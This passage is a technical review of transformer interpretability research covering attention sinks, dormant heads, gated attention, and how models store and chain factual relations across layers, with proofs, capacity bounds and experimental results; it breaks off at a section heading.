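*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in work on running models over long streams of text. A model can save memory by keeping only its most recent tokens, but its predictions get much worse unless it also keeps the first few. The paper compares two 160-million-parameter models, one trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every sample. For stable predictions, that model needed to keep only the sink token in addition to recent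 ones, while the ordinary model needed several initial tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the observation to 2019, when researchers described it as "null attention" or a "no-op".

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measured how common sinks are, counting a head as having one if the first token received more than 0.3 of its attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads had a sink on natural text and 91% did on random tokens. The share fell to zero when the input was a single repeated token, because every position then has the same internal vector and the first token no longer stands out.

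These percentages overstate how many heads are silent, because a head that just passes the threshold still gives most of its attention to other tokens. Barbero and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 and found sinks in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Even then, a head is silent only if the value vector at the sink is small. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B the first token's value vectors were much smaller than other tokens'. Its keys were small too, but they pointed in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which gave them high attention scores.

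Sinks develop during training. Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings, for 20,000 steps on 5 billion tokens. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then became more pronounced. They appeared later with a lower learning rate, and they disappeared when the model had too little training data and overfitted.

### Heads that switch on and off

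*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a head uses its sink to stay silent when the model doesn't need that head, which the sink measurements don't show. The first test uses a small model and a task called Bigram-Backcopy, with text made of 64 characters. The next character usually depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare. But after "t", "e" or a space, the model must repeat the character before that trigger.

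In a transformer trained with one layer and one head, the head attended to the previous character at a trigger in order to copy it. Everywhere else it attended to the start token, which had the smallest value vector. Removing the attention output ruined the copying but didn't affect predictions at the other positions, while removing the MLP's output reduced those predictions to near chance. The head therefore added almost nothing where it attended to the start token.

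Guo and colleagues attribute this pattern to two effects that reinforce each other. When other tokens' values would only make the prediction worse, training shifts attention to the token with the smallest value. More attention on that token then pushes its value down further. In a simplified version of the model, they prove that if the start token's value is small and constant, its attention score grows like $\tfrac12 \log t$ with training time $t$. In the trained model, the score kept rising and the value kept shrinking long after the task error had almost vanished. Neither happened with ReLU attention.

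They found a similar head in Llama 2-7B, head 25 in layer 16. It attended to various tokens in code from GitHub, but mostly to the first token in Wikipedia text. Setting its output to zero made the model's predictions clearly worse on the code but had little effect on the Wikipedia text. Together, the attention pattern and the intervention are good evidence that the head is silent when the model doesn't need it.

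Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that activates under a much narrower condition. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The start token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest. They call attending to the start token an approximate no-op, meaning it changes the residual stream as little as possible.

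Trained heads may switch on differently from the filter heads. In the filter circuit, the start token's score at "spouse" is $\beta^2$ for the silent head and zero for the active one. Guo and colleagues appended each of 128 random tokens to a test phrase for OLMo-7B and recorded the attention scores in layer 24. The first token's score hardly depended on which token they appended, while other scores varied much more. A head with a nearly constant start-token score is silent by default and becomes active only when another token scores higher. The filter circuit could also work this way if the start token always scored $\beta^2/2$, which is above the silent head's other scores of zero and below the active head's $\beta^2$.

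### Sinks as protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose another reason for sinks. Attention averages information across tokens, and repeated averaging makes the tokens' vectors more alike, until they are indistinguishable. They call this over-mixing. A sink limits over-mixing because attention to the first token does not mix the other tokens. Deeper models and longer contexts involve more averaging, so they should have stronger sinks.

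To test this, they changed a single word in a Gemma 7B prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens' vectors. The change spread much further when they removed the start token. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Sinks were nearly absent at a context length of 128 and common at longer ones, although the models' validation losses were similar. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a sink above 0.8 rose from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

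The context-length result is the strongest support for over-mixing. A model with short contexts presumably also has heads that are irrelevant to many inputs, so the need to silence those heads would not by itself explain why the model lacks sinks. The Llama result is weaker evidence because a larger model may have more specialised heads, in which case any one input would need a smaller share of them.

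Another experiment shows how much a model can depend on its sink. Barbero and colleagues trained one model with the start token always in first position. Removing it at test time cut the share of heads with a sink from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Heads without a sink could write unwanted information, as in the masking calculation, but they would also mix the tokens more, so the result does not distinguish between the two explanations. A model trained without a start token still formed sinks, on whatever token came first.

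The two accounts are partly compatible, since Barbero and colleagues also treat the sink as a way to make heads inactive. Over-mixing could explain why training favours inactive heads, while the active-dormant account describes when a particular head becomes active. The over-mixing account does not require a head to respond to the question.

### Architectures that remove the sink

If heads use sinks to stay silent, giving them another way to do so should make the sinks disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tried this at scale. They multiplied each head's output $Y$ by a gate computed from the vector $X$ at the current position:

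$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ gives values between 0 and 1. A gate near zero silences the head no matter where the head attends. In the filter circuit, a gate that depended on the relevant sign of the relation's code could silence the head without attention to the start token.

Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants, using 1.7-billion-parameter dense models and 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Adding a gate cut the first token's average share of attention across layers from 46.7% to 4.8%, and its share in layer 21 from 83% to 4%. In 15-billion-parameter models trained on 400 billion tokens, gating also lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.03 to 5.76.

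The drop in first-token attention shows that large models can work without a strong sink. This fits the idea that sinks keep heads silent. It also fits the over-mixing explanation, because a closed gate stops a head from mixing tokens. The gate also makes the head's output a non-linear function of its input, and Qiu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in predictions to this, so the improvement doesn't show that sinks are harmful.

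Gu and colleagues removed the constraint itself. With sigmoid attention, where each weight depends only on its own score and the weights need not sum to one, no sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters. They compare the sink to a bias that absorbs attention without contributing to the output. If the sink's value is exactly zero, its only effect is to add a term to the softmax's denominator. A learned term $b$ could therefore replace the token:

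$$h = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}\, W_{OV}x_j}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

When every score $s_j$ is well below $b$, the output is close to zero. Masking the start token would no longer make the head attend to other tokens.

### Whether relation heads fall silent this way

The two switching heads show that trained heads can use a sink to switch off, but neither head chooses between relations. The one in Llama 2-7B responds to the kind of text, and the one in Gemma 7B responds to an apostrophe. A relation head would have to switch off when only the relation changes, for example from "Ada's spouse" to "Ada's mother". The overall sink rate can't show whether any head does this. Gu and colleagues found that the rate hardly changes between kinds of text, even though individual heads, such as the one in Llama 2-7B, clearly behave differently.

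In the hand-built design with one head per relation, each head would attend to Ada for a single relation and be silent for all the others. In the hand-built filter circuit, each head would be silent for half the relations and would read the relation token's own position for the rest. Under either design, masking the sink should harm the answer mainly when the head would otherwise be silent.

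## From one relation to a chain of relations

The attention-only filter circuit works for a single relation but not for a chain of relations. Ravfogel and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.3 that a transformer with $k$ layers can answer every $k$-hop question, and give two constructions. The first looks up each entity in turn, so Carl appears as an intermediate result. The second stores the answers to whole chains in Ada's vector and never looks up Carl.

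In both constructions, attention only fetches information from other tokens, and MLPs do the selecting.

### Looking up each entity in turn

The key-value construction stores the facts in MLP weights, so a token's vector only has to identify an entity or a relation. The vector uses binary numbers, with $d_S = \lceil\log_2 N\rceil$ digits for an entity and $d_R = \lceil\log_2 R\rceil$ for a relation. Ada's vector contains her number, an empty space for a relation, a flag marking her as the subject, and a marker for the relation that comes next. Every layer then performs the same three steps.

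1. An attention head at Ada's position finds the relation token that matches the marker and copies its number into the empty space.
2. The MLP compares the entity $s'$ and the relation $r'$ at that position with all $NR$ possible pairs. The neuron for the pair $(s, r)$ computes $[1 - \delta(s,s') - \delta(r,r')]_+$, where $\delta$ counts the digits in which two binary numbers differ. This gives 1 for the right pair and 0 for every other.
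3. Further MLP layers replace the entity's number with that of $g_r(s)$, clear the relation and advance the marker.

For "the mother of Ada's spouse", layer 1 fetches "spouse", activates the neuron for (Ada, spouse) and replaces Ada's number with Carl's. Layer 2 fetches "mother", activates the neuron for (Carl, mother) and writes Dora's number. Between the two layers, the residual stream explicitly contains the bridge entity, Carl.

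The proof puts the name first in the input, which conflicts with the usual causal mask because Ada's position would have to read relations to its right. The construction works if the name comes last, as in "the mother of the spouse of Ada". It also works with the name first if each relation token copies the entity's number from the token before it. The token "spouse" can copy Ada's number and look up Carl, and "mother" can then copy Carl's number. This hardly changes the sizes.

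Any entity can turn up at any hop, so each of the $k$ layers needs its own copy of all $NR$ facts. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, found signs of this in trained models. They measured how a transformer's capacity for two-hop questions grows with its size. The results suggested that the model has to learn each fact twice without chain of thought, but only once with it. The evidence is indirect, and supervised probes did not confirm the duplication.

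### Pruning a tree of stored answers

The tree construction puts the facts in the subject vectors instead. Ada's vector contains the final answer for every sequence of $k$ relations, sorted by the first relation, then the second, and so on. With the four relations from the earlier example and two hops, it contains 16 answers in four blocks, one for each first relation. The "spouse" block contains Carl's mother, spouse, boss and teacher.

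In layer $\ell$, the $\ell$-th relation token copies the remaining answers from the token before it. An MLP then keeps the block for that relation and sets the others to zero. It has one neuron for each binary digit of each stored answer, which passes the digit on only if the relation and the position both match. Another MLP layer moves that block to the front, where the next layer reads it.

| Stage | Key-value version | Tree version |
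|---|---|---|
| Start | Ada | 16 two-hop answers |
| After layer 1 ("spouse") | Carl | Dora, Ada, Nora, Paul |
| After layer 2 ("mother") | Dora | Dora |

In the tree version, no layer computes Carl. But the four answers that remain after layer 1 are his mother, spouse, boss and teacher, the same answers as in his own one-hop answer stack. Because relations in this theory are one-to-one, these answers identify him. A linear probe could therefore learn to decode "Carl" from the vector that holds them, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network had looked him up.

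The patching test with Ivan could distinguish the two versions. In the key-value version, if Ivan's number replaces Carl's, layer 2 returns Olga. In the tree version, Ivan's vector in his own prompt contains 16 two-hop answers, which layer 2 would incorrectly process as one-hop answers.

### How much one pass has to store

Theorem 4.2 gives a minimum size for any transformer that answers all $k$-hop questions in one pass without error. Let $W$ be the number of bits in the attention and MLP weights, and $D$ the number of bits in one token's vector. Then, for at least two relations and two hops,

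$$W \ge \max\{\mathcal{B}_{\text{global}},\ \mathcal{B}_{\text{local}}\} - RD,$$

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{global}} = (R-1)N\log_2\!\left(\frac{N}{e}\right) - ND, \qquad \mathcal{B}_{\text{local}} = p\left[R^k(\log_2 N - 1) - D\right],$$

where $p = \lfloor N/(2R^{2k}) \rfloor$.

The global part comes from counting possible sets of facts. Each relation maps the $N$ subjects one-to-one onto themselves, so there are $N!$ possibilities for one relation and $(N!)^R$ for all of them. If two sets of facts give the same answers to every $k$-hop question, each relation in one set equals the corresponding relation in the other after a reshuffling of the subjects that is the same for every relation. There are $N!$ reshufflings, so there are at least $(N!)^{R-1}$ different answer tables. The network needs a different setting of its $W + ND + RD$ bits for each table.

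The local part uses a smaller group of subjects whose trees of answers do not overlap. After choosing each subject, the proof discards the on the order of $R^{2k}$ people whose trees might overlap with that subject's. This gives $p$ subjects with $R^k$ answers each, all of which can vary independently. Questions about them use only the vectors of those $p$ subjects and of the relations, so the weights must supply any remaining information.

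Leaving aside logarithmic factors, Ravfogel and colleagues distinguish three regimes.

- If $D < R$, a subject's vector is too small for even its one-hop answers. The global part then requires the weights to store most of the facts, as they do in the key-value version.
- If $D > R^k$, the whole tree fits in the vector, and both parts of the bound vanish.
- If $R < D < R^k$, the local part dominates and requires $W$ to be at least about $N/R^k$.

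They suspect that the weights need more bits in the third regime than their argument shows. If $D = R^a$ for some $a < k$, they expect the weights to need about $N/R^a$ bits, but their argument only gives $N/R^k$.

The proof for this regime also has a problem, because its count leaves out the unembedding. The vectors of possible answers can store facts too, and the network uses these vectors to pick its output. A simple two-hop design, not among the paper's constructions, uses this extra storage. Each person gets a second stack that records the relations in reverse, so Dora's "mother" slot contains Carl, the person whose mother she is. Layer 1 selects Carl from Ada's ordinary stack. Layer 2 puts Carl's code in the "mother" slot of an otherwise empty reversed stack. The unembedding compares the result with everyone's vector, and Dora scores highest because only she has Carl in that slot.

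This design stores no facts in the weights, and $D$ grows only like $R \log N$. With more than a few relations and enough subjects, it uses fewer bits than the local bound allows. The bound therefore needs an extra assumption, for example that the codes for the answers are fixed in advance, independently of the facts. The global part doesn't need this assumption because it already counts all $N$ vectors.

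### Why writing out the steps helps

With chain of thought, one layer is enough for any number of hops. In the construction for Theorem 4.4, a subject's vector contains the subject's number and its one-hop answers. The model answers the question about Ada as follows.

1. At the last token of the question, the attention head fetches Ada's number, and the model writes "Ada" again.
2. At the new "Ada", the head fetches the first relation, "spouse". Ada's one-hop answers are already in the vector at this position, so the MLP can select Carl, and the model writes "Carl".
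3. "Carl" enters the network with his own one-hop answers. The head fetches "mother", the MLP selects Dora, and the model writes "Dora".

A single pass can use only the input vectors of the tokens in the question. Once the model writes "Carl", the next pass can also use Carl's vector, so Ada's vector doesn't need to contain anything about Carl's mother. The same layer handles every hop, and the vectors grow with $k$ only because they need a longer position marker. Answering this way takes $k+1$ passes instead of one.

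The exact dimensions in the proofs show how large the differences are. In an example with 1,000 subjects, 10 relations and three hops, an entity's number has 10 binary digits and a relation's has four.

| | Key-value | Tree | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Passes | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Dimensions per token | 22 | 10,008 | 122 |
| Main MLP neurons per layer | 10,000 | up to 10,000 | 100 |
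| Numbers in the subject table | 22,000 | about 10 million | 122,000 |

Of the tree's 10,008 dimensions, 10,000 hold 1,000 answers of 10 digits each, and the other eight hold the relation and position. The 122 dimensions for written steps include 100 for the one-hop answers. (The proof of Theorem 4.4 defines the length of an entity's number as $\log_2 R$, evidently a misprint for $\log_2 N$.) A fourth hop would raise the three dimensions to 23, 100,009 and 124.

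At this size, the lower bound does not require a single-pass network to use such large vectors. The global part requires about 54,000 bits of weights if each vector has 22 bits, and none once each vector has about 76 bits. The local part imposes no requirement because $p = 0$. With 10 relations and three hops, the local part would apply only if there were at least two million subjects.

### Training one layer with and without written steps

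Ravfogel and colleagues also trained networks on chains of one, two and four hops, with 2,048 subjects, 2 to 16 relations and 256-dimensional vectors. Each network had one layer, with one attention head and an MLP. They trained every combination with and without chain of thought, and with entity vectors either learned or frozen at random values. They averaged each result over three runs.

| | Learned vectors | Frozen vectors |
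|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | near-perfect throughout, including four hops with 16 relations | succeeds only with one hop and very few relations |
| No chain of thought | accuracy falls sharply as hops and relations increase | fails in nearly all cases |

The written steps in this experiment were more explicit than those in the proof. The text repeated each relation before giving its answer, so the model could copy the relation in one step and apply it in the next. Training also rewarded every correct intermediate entity. The main accuracy figures come from tests that supplied the correct earlier steps, but supplying them made little difference for the models with learned vectors. In one four-hop case, accuracy was 0.998 with the correct steps supplied and 0.991 when the model wrote every step itself.

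The failures without chain of thought are harder to interpret. The paper attributes them to a lack of space in the vectors, and for most combinations the tree would be too large. For example, two hops with 16 relations would need more than 2,800 dimensions. But the tree would fit for two hops with two or four relations and for four hops with two relations, where it needs at most 182 dimensions. The key-value version would not fit, since it needs at least 4,096 neurons and the MLP had 1,024.

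Both constructions also use $k$ layers, while these networks had only one, so the experiment can't show whether the networks were limited by their vector size or by their number of layers. Testing deeper networks with the same vector size would help separate these two explanations.

### What deeper networks learn

Deeper networks can learn to chain stored facts without writing out the intermediate steps. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture (12 layers) from scratch on invented facts about 500 entities and 20 relations. The training text included every fact but only some of the multi-hop questions. Given enough training questions, the model's accuracy on unseen questions reached 99.9% for two hops and 100% for three and four.

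The model's success on unseen questions suggests that it was not simply storing a tree. A tree stores a separate answer for each chain, so training on some chains would not supply the answers to others.

Patching supported the same conclusion. In the four-hop model, Yao and colleagues replaced the vector at the last token with one from a question that differed in only one entity in the chain. Changing the first entity had the strongest effect in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities mattered in deeper layers. This resembles the key-value construction, with all the lookups happening at the end of the question.

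The number of possible chains still affects how much training the model needs. It took 20,000 training questions to learn two hops, 200,000 for three and two million for four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops. The number of questions needed therefore depends mainly on the number of relation combinations, not on the number of facts in a chain. Training on two-hop questions first, then adding three-hop and four-hop ones, reduced the requirement for four hops from two million to 100,000. Mixing all the questions from the start helped much less.

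Johnston and colleagues found that, with suitable datasets, very small models memorised each two-hop answer independently, even though they would have done better by composing the facts.

### Depth limits when the facts are in the prompt

The constructions so far keep the facts in the weights or the subject vectors. If the facts are in the prompt, the network has to move them between positions through attention, and this creates a different bottleneck. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, study a prompt that lists everyone's mother and everyone's profession, then asks for the profession of John's mother. Each list has $n$ entries. They prove that a single attention layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

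$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n,$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the dimension of each head's output and $p$ the number of bits per coordinate.

Their proof uses three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier knows the question, such as what John's mother does for a living. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier, but not to each other. Even if Grace tells Xavier that John's mother is Helen, Faye doesn't know that he needs Helen's profession. To be sure he can answer, she must send her whole list, which takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. In an attention layer, the tokens holding Faye's list can contribute only $d$ numbers to each head's weighted sum and one number to the total that normalizes it. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, that is $H(d+1)p$ bits.

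With 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, as in the smallest GPT-2, and 16-bit numbers, the theorem applies to lists of more than about 1,200 entries. The minimum error rate it guarantees is close to zero at that size and never exceeds one third.

Peng and colleagues note that the theorem's argument also applies to a single lookup, such as a prompt that lists birthplaces and ends "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token. Before the first layer, that token's vector contains nothing about Einstein, so no first-layer head at that position can search for his entry. A second layer can search for it after the first has moved his name to the last token, but the theorem does not cover that case.

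They also prove a limit for one-layer models that write out their steps. When the task is to apply a function many times, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$. The chain in their proof has a length of that same order, so the result means a few written steps cannot cover a very long chain. This is compatible with Theorem 4.4, which uses about one step per hop.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the communication argument to $L$ layers. It treats each layer as a round of messages of $2Hdp$ bits each and proves a limit for a task called $L$-sequential function composition.

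When the facts are in the prompt, the number of layers can grow more slowly than the number of hops. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives a construction for $k$-hop induction, which chains the kind of lookup that an induction head performs. The construction uses vectors of fixed dimension and $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor + 2$ layers with one head each. For 16 hops, it needs six layers, compared with 17 for the method that Guo, Zhu and colleagues found in their trained model. The basic idea behind such savings is to double the number of completed hops. If every position already has the result of one hop, each can read the result stored at the position its own hop leads to, which completes two hops. Another layer can make this four. The paper also proves that the number of layers must grow with $\log k$, assuming an unproven conjecture and a limited width.

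Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, derives a minimum of $\log_3(2k)$ layers for a similar task. The derivation makes the simplifying assumptions that a position can attend only to positions with which it already shares some information, and that it then receives everything they contain. The stretch of the chain that a position holds can therefore roughly triple in each layer. By this formula, five hops need at least three layers. One hop needs only one, but an induction head needs two, so the real minimum can be higher. In Muşat's experiments too, having enough layers was not sufficient, since none of 64 models with one to eight layers learned three hops when the training target was only the end of the chain.

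### Why stored facts have different limits

Doubling depends on each fact in the prompt having its own position. This lets the network combine neighbouring facts at many positions at once, even before it has identified which chain answers the question. Facts stored in an MLP's weights have no position, so the network can retrieve Carl's mother only after it has identified Carl, unless it stored the combined answer during training.

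By contrast, when facts are stored in the model, only the question has to pass through attention, so the limit of $n \log_2 n$ bits does not apply. Yao and colleagues also note that the multi-layer result for facts in the prompt does not apply to their task. Storing facts instead requires large enough weights and vectors, and Theorem 4.2 is an attempt to measure the required size.

Yao and colleagues also prove a depth limit for stored facts. For some sets of relations, a transformer needs

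$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

layers, where $d$ is now the full width of the residual stream. The theorem assumes that attention patterns do not depend on the entity and that $k$ is at most the number of entities minus two. In their questions, the name comes after the relations, so the four tokens from the name onwards must get all their information about the relations through attention, which can supply at most $4LHpd$ bits. For long enough chains, this is too little to specify which composed function to apply.

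This limit is far too weak to explain the behaviour of their trained model. With 16-bit numbers, $8pdH$ is about 1.2 million for the smallest GPT-2, so the formula requires a second layer only for chains with more hops than that, and would allow a single layer for four hops. Training found the layer-by-layer lookups that Yao and colleagues observed, but their theorem does not show that the network had to work this way.

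## Relation lookups found in trained models

The proofs don't show whether training produces a stack of answers and a selector. There is now good evidence that it can for a single relation, at least in small networks that learn invented facts. Large pretrained models also gather many facts about a subject in one place, but they seem to select the right one through several mechanisms at once.

### Learned vectors as answer stacks

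Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations and vectors of 32 to 768 dimensions. Every relation took its answers from the same set of 4,096. Because attention was fixed and uniform, these experiments test the MLP selector, not the attention-only filter.

As a control, they froze the entities' input vectors at random values and trained everything else, so the weights had to store the facts, as in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*.

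Both versions could memorise every fact, but with 16 relations the one with frozen vectors needed 512 dimensions and the one with learned vectors only 128. The gap grows with the number of subjects. For eight relations, Ravfogel and colleagues searched for the smallest dimension that gave 95% accuracy as the number of subjects rose from 128 to 32,768. With learned vectors, this dimension grew by a roughly constant amount each time the number of subjects doubled. With frozen vectors, it grew in proportion to the number of subjects when the MLP had 64 hidden neurons, and in proportion to the square root of that number when the MLP's width grew with the dimension. Both frozen-vector rates are consistent with a network that stores its facts in the MLP, because the number of MLP weights grows like $d$ in the first case and like $d^2$ in the second.

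The stack in the proof has 1,152 entries for 16 relations, but the trained network answered 99% of questions correctly with vectors of only 64 dimensions. Choosing among 4,096 answers takes 12 bits, so a subject's 16 answers take 192 bits, or three bits per dimension. An entry that can only be $+1$ or $-1$ holds one bit, so the trained entries must take more than two values.

To test whether the vectors contained the answers, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted one linear map per relation, from the subject's vector to the answer's vector. They fitted each map on some subjects and tested it on others. The maps were nearly perfect for every relation when the vectors were learned and large enough, but performed at chance when the vectors were frozen. Because the facts were random, a map could not have predicted a new subject's answer from those of other subjects, so the vectors had to contain the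 answers in a form that was the same for all subjects.

### Swapping one answer, then all of them

A linear map can find answers that the MLP never uses, so Ravfogel and colleagues also intervened on the vectors. In the Ada example, they computed the smallest change to her vector that would make the map for "spouse" return Ivan instead of Carl. If the MLP is a selector, the network should then answer "Ivan" when asked about her spouse and still answer "Ruth" when asked about her mother. They combined the two success rates into one score, which was high wherever the network had enough capacity. The score somewhat overstates the result, because it depends on how many directions of the linear map they kept, and they reported the best choice for each network.

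In a second test, they froze the trained network and drew new random facts. They used the fitted maps to calculate subject vectors that would encode the new answers, without further training. The frozen MLP answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly. An MLP that had stored the original facts in its weights could not have done this, so this one must have learned to select whichever answer the subject vector held for a given relation. Some errors were to be expected because the calculation has many more equations than unknowns, so it gives only a best fit.

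The same transfer failed in the network with frozen vectors, but we can infer little about its MLP from that failure. There were no working linear maps from which to calculate the new vectors, so they were essentially random.

### Right subject, wrong relation

If the vectors are too small, the answers in the stack should interfere with each other. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by classifying every wrong answer in a setup with 4,096 subjects and 16 relations.

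| Input vectors | Dimensions | Accuracy | Errors that answer another relation for the same subject | Median rank of right answer, on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 16 | 0.03 | 41% | 114 |
| Learned | 24 | 0.06 | 78% | 36 |
| Learned | 32 | 0.13 | 81% | 13 |
| Learned | 48 | 0.59 | 84% | 3 |
| Learned | 64 | 0.99 | 70% | 2 |
| Frozen | 128 | 0.07 | 10% | 124 |
| Frozen | 256 | 0.55 | 39% | 7 |
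| Random guess | – | – | 0.37% | about 2,048 |

From 24 to 48 dimensions, 78–84% of the network's errors were answers to a different relation for the same subject. Asked about Ada's spouse, for example, it would name her boss or her teacher. At 48 dimensions, it gave 36% of the probability to the right answer and 34% to the subject's 15 other answers combined.

Networks with frozen vectors made this error much less often than the others at similar accuracy. The rates were 10% against 78% when both accuracies were near 0.07, and 39% against 84% when both were a little under 0.6. But even 39% is about a hundred times the rate for random guessing. Two questions about the same subject give the MLP similar inputs, which presumably makes their answers easy to confuse wherever the facts are stored. A single such error is therefore weak evidence of a stack, and only the high rate points to one.

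Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that hallucinations in large models, such as confusing one capital city with another, may have a similar cause. But that example is the opposite error, in which the model looks up the right relation for the wrong subject. In their experiment, only about 3% of the errors gave the answer for a subject with a similar vector.

### Probing pretrained models for a stack

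Real names often span several tokens, so a pretrained model can't keep a person's whole stack in one input vector and would have to assemble it in its layers. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for signs of this by fitting a linear probe for each relation at every layer of five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. The 42 relations covered people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, and Claude, Anthropic's language model, compiled the facts. Each probe was trained to predict the unembedding vector of the answer's first token from the subject's vector.

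At the best layer, the right token ranked first among the whole vocabulary for 58–66% of facts about people, depending on the model, and for 33–46% of facts about films. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test in three of the models on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to a database of facts, keeping only facts that the model knew. The probes put the right token first 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer.

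Always guessing the most common answer is an easy baseline to beat, because real facts, unlike the random ones, are partly predictable. For example, a probe can learn that people called Giovanni tend to speak Italian. On T-REx, the probes for the two Llama models were right about 85% of the time for the languages a person speaks but only 30–35% for place of birth. A probe on the input vectors, before any layer has run, is a harder baseline. For people, the mean reciprocal rank of the right token was 0.44 on the input vectors and 0.69 at the best layer. The layers do add information about the answers, but much of the probes' success was already possible from the name.

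It is also unclear where in the network the answers are easiest to read. Ravfogel and colleagues place the best layer roughly 50–80% of the way through, but in their results it falls in that range for only 4 of the 25 combinations of model and category, and for 11 it is the last layer. Accuracy levels off in the upper layers, so the exact peak may mean little, but the layer at which an answer becomes readable does matter for multi-hop questions.

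The main gap is that Ravfogel and colleagues did not swap answers in these models or test whether an MLP selects among those answers. They acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational. The probes show that a subject's vector contains information about many of its answers, which every mechanism discussed here would require.

They also trained a one-layer model on about 184,000 sentences that expressed the same kinds of facts. In that model, the probes ranked 71% of answers first when applied to the input vectors, but only 52% when applied after the layer. At the subject's position, the model is trained to predict the next word of the sentence, which doesn't push the layer to preserve the stack there. When every name and answer had its own token, the probes succeeded more than 97% of the time.

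### How GPT-2 and GPT-J fetch an answer

The best-known account of how a pretrained model uses this information is more than three years old and comes from two models that are small by current standards. Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J, testing each on about 1,200 questions it had answered correctly. They found three steps.

1. Early MLPs add facts about the subject to the vector at its last token. In GPT-2, switching off ten early MLP layers removed about 88% of the related words that they could decode from that vector. Switching off attention removed less than 30%.
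2. Information about the relation reaches the last position of the prompt. Blocking this route lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%.
3. In later layers, the last position attends to the subject and receives the answer. Blocking this lowered the probability by up to 60%.

The first step looks like building a stack, except that here the MLPs build it instead of the input vectors. In GPT-2, the model's answer was the top token in some attention layer's output for 68.2% of the questions, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. When attention extracted the answer, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention was doing more than copying the strongest fact.

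But a head's value-output matrix is fixed, so which heads contribute must depend on the relation. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose parameters encoded the exact pairing of subject and answer. This is closer to the hand-built design with one head per relation than to the filter. The heads were less specialised than in that design, though, as those with the most pairings each encoded hundreds.

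### Answers that win by addition

A model can also find the right answer without removing the wrong ones. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b. They measured how much each attention head raised the score of each possible answer and which words in the prompt that contribution came from, and they sorted the heads into types.

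- Subject heads get their contribution mostly from the subject and raise facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads get theirs mostly from the relation and raise many possible answers to it, such as "Italy" and "Spain".
- Mixed heads do both.

MLPs at the last position also raise the scores of the relation's typical answers. Every source adds to the score of "Italy", so it ends up highest. If, for Kobe Bryant, the subject heads add 2 to the scores of "basketball", "NBA" and "Lakers", and the relation heads add 2 to "basketball", "tennis" and "golf", then "basketball" scores 4 and the other four words score 2. After the softmax, "basketball" is about seven times as likely as any one of them.

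Subject heads often contribute even when they are not needed. With the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raised the score for "basketball". In the hand-built design with one head per relation, this head would have contributed nothing. Chughtai and colleagues say the relation sometimes affects where subject heads attend, so the two accounts partly overlap.

Addition works only if each relation has its own kind of answer. In the experiments with random facts, every entity appears as an answer to every relation, so knowing that the question is about a spouse doesn't rule anyone out, and all of Ada's answers would score equally. The real-world relations "mother" and "spouse" come close to this, because the answers to both are people. A model that can tell Ruth from Carl has to treat Ada's answers differently depending on the relation, either through attention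 or in an MLP.

The evidence has other limits. Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten dataset and relied mainly on direct logit attribution, which Janiak and colleagues showed can mislead. Preliminary results from Chughtai and colleagues also suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

### A head that maps countries to capitals

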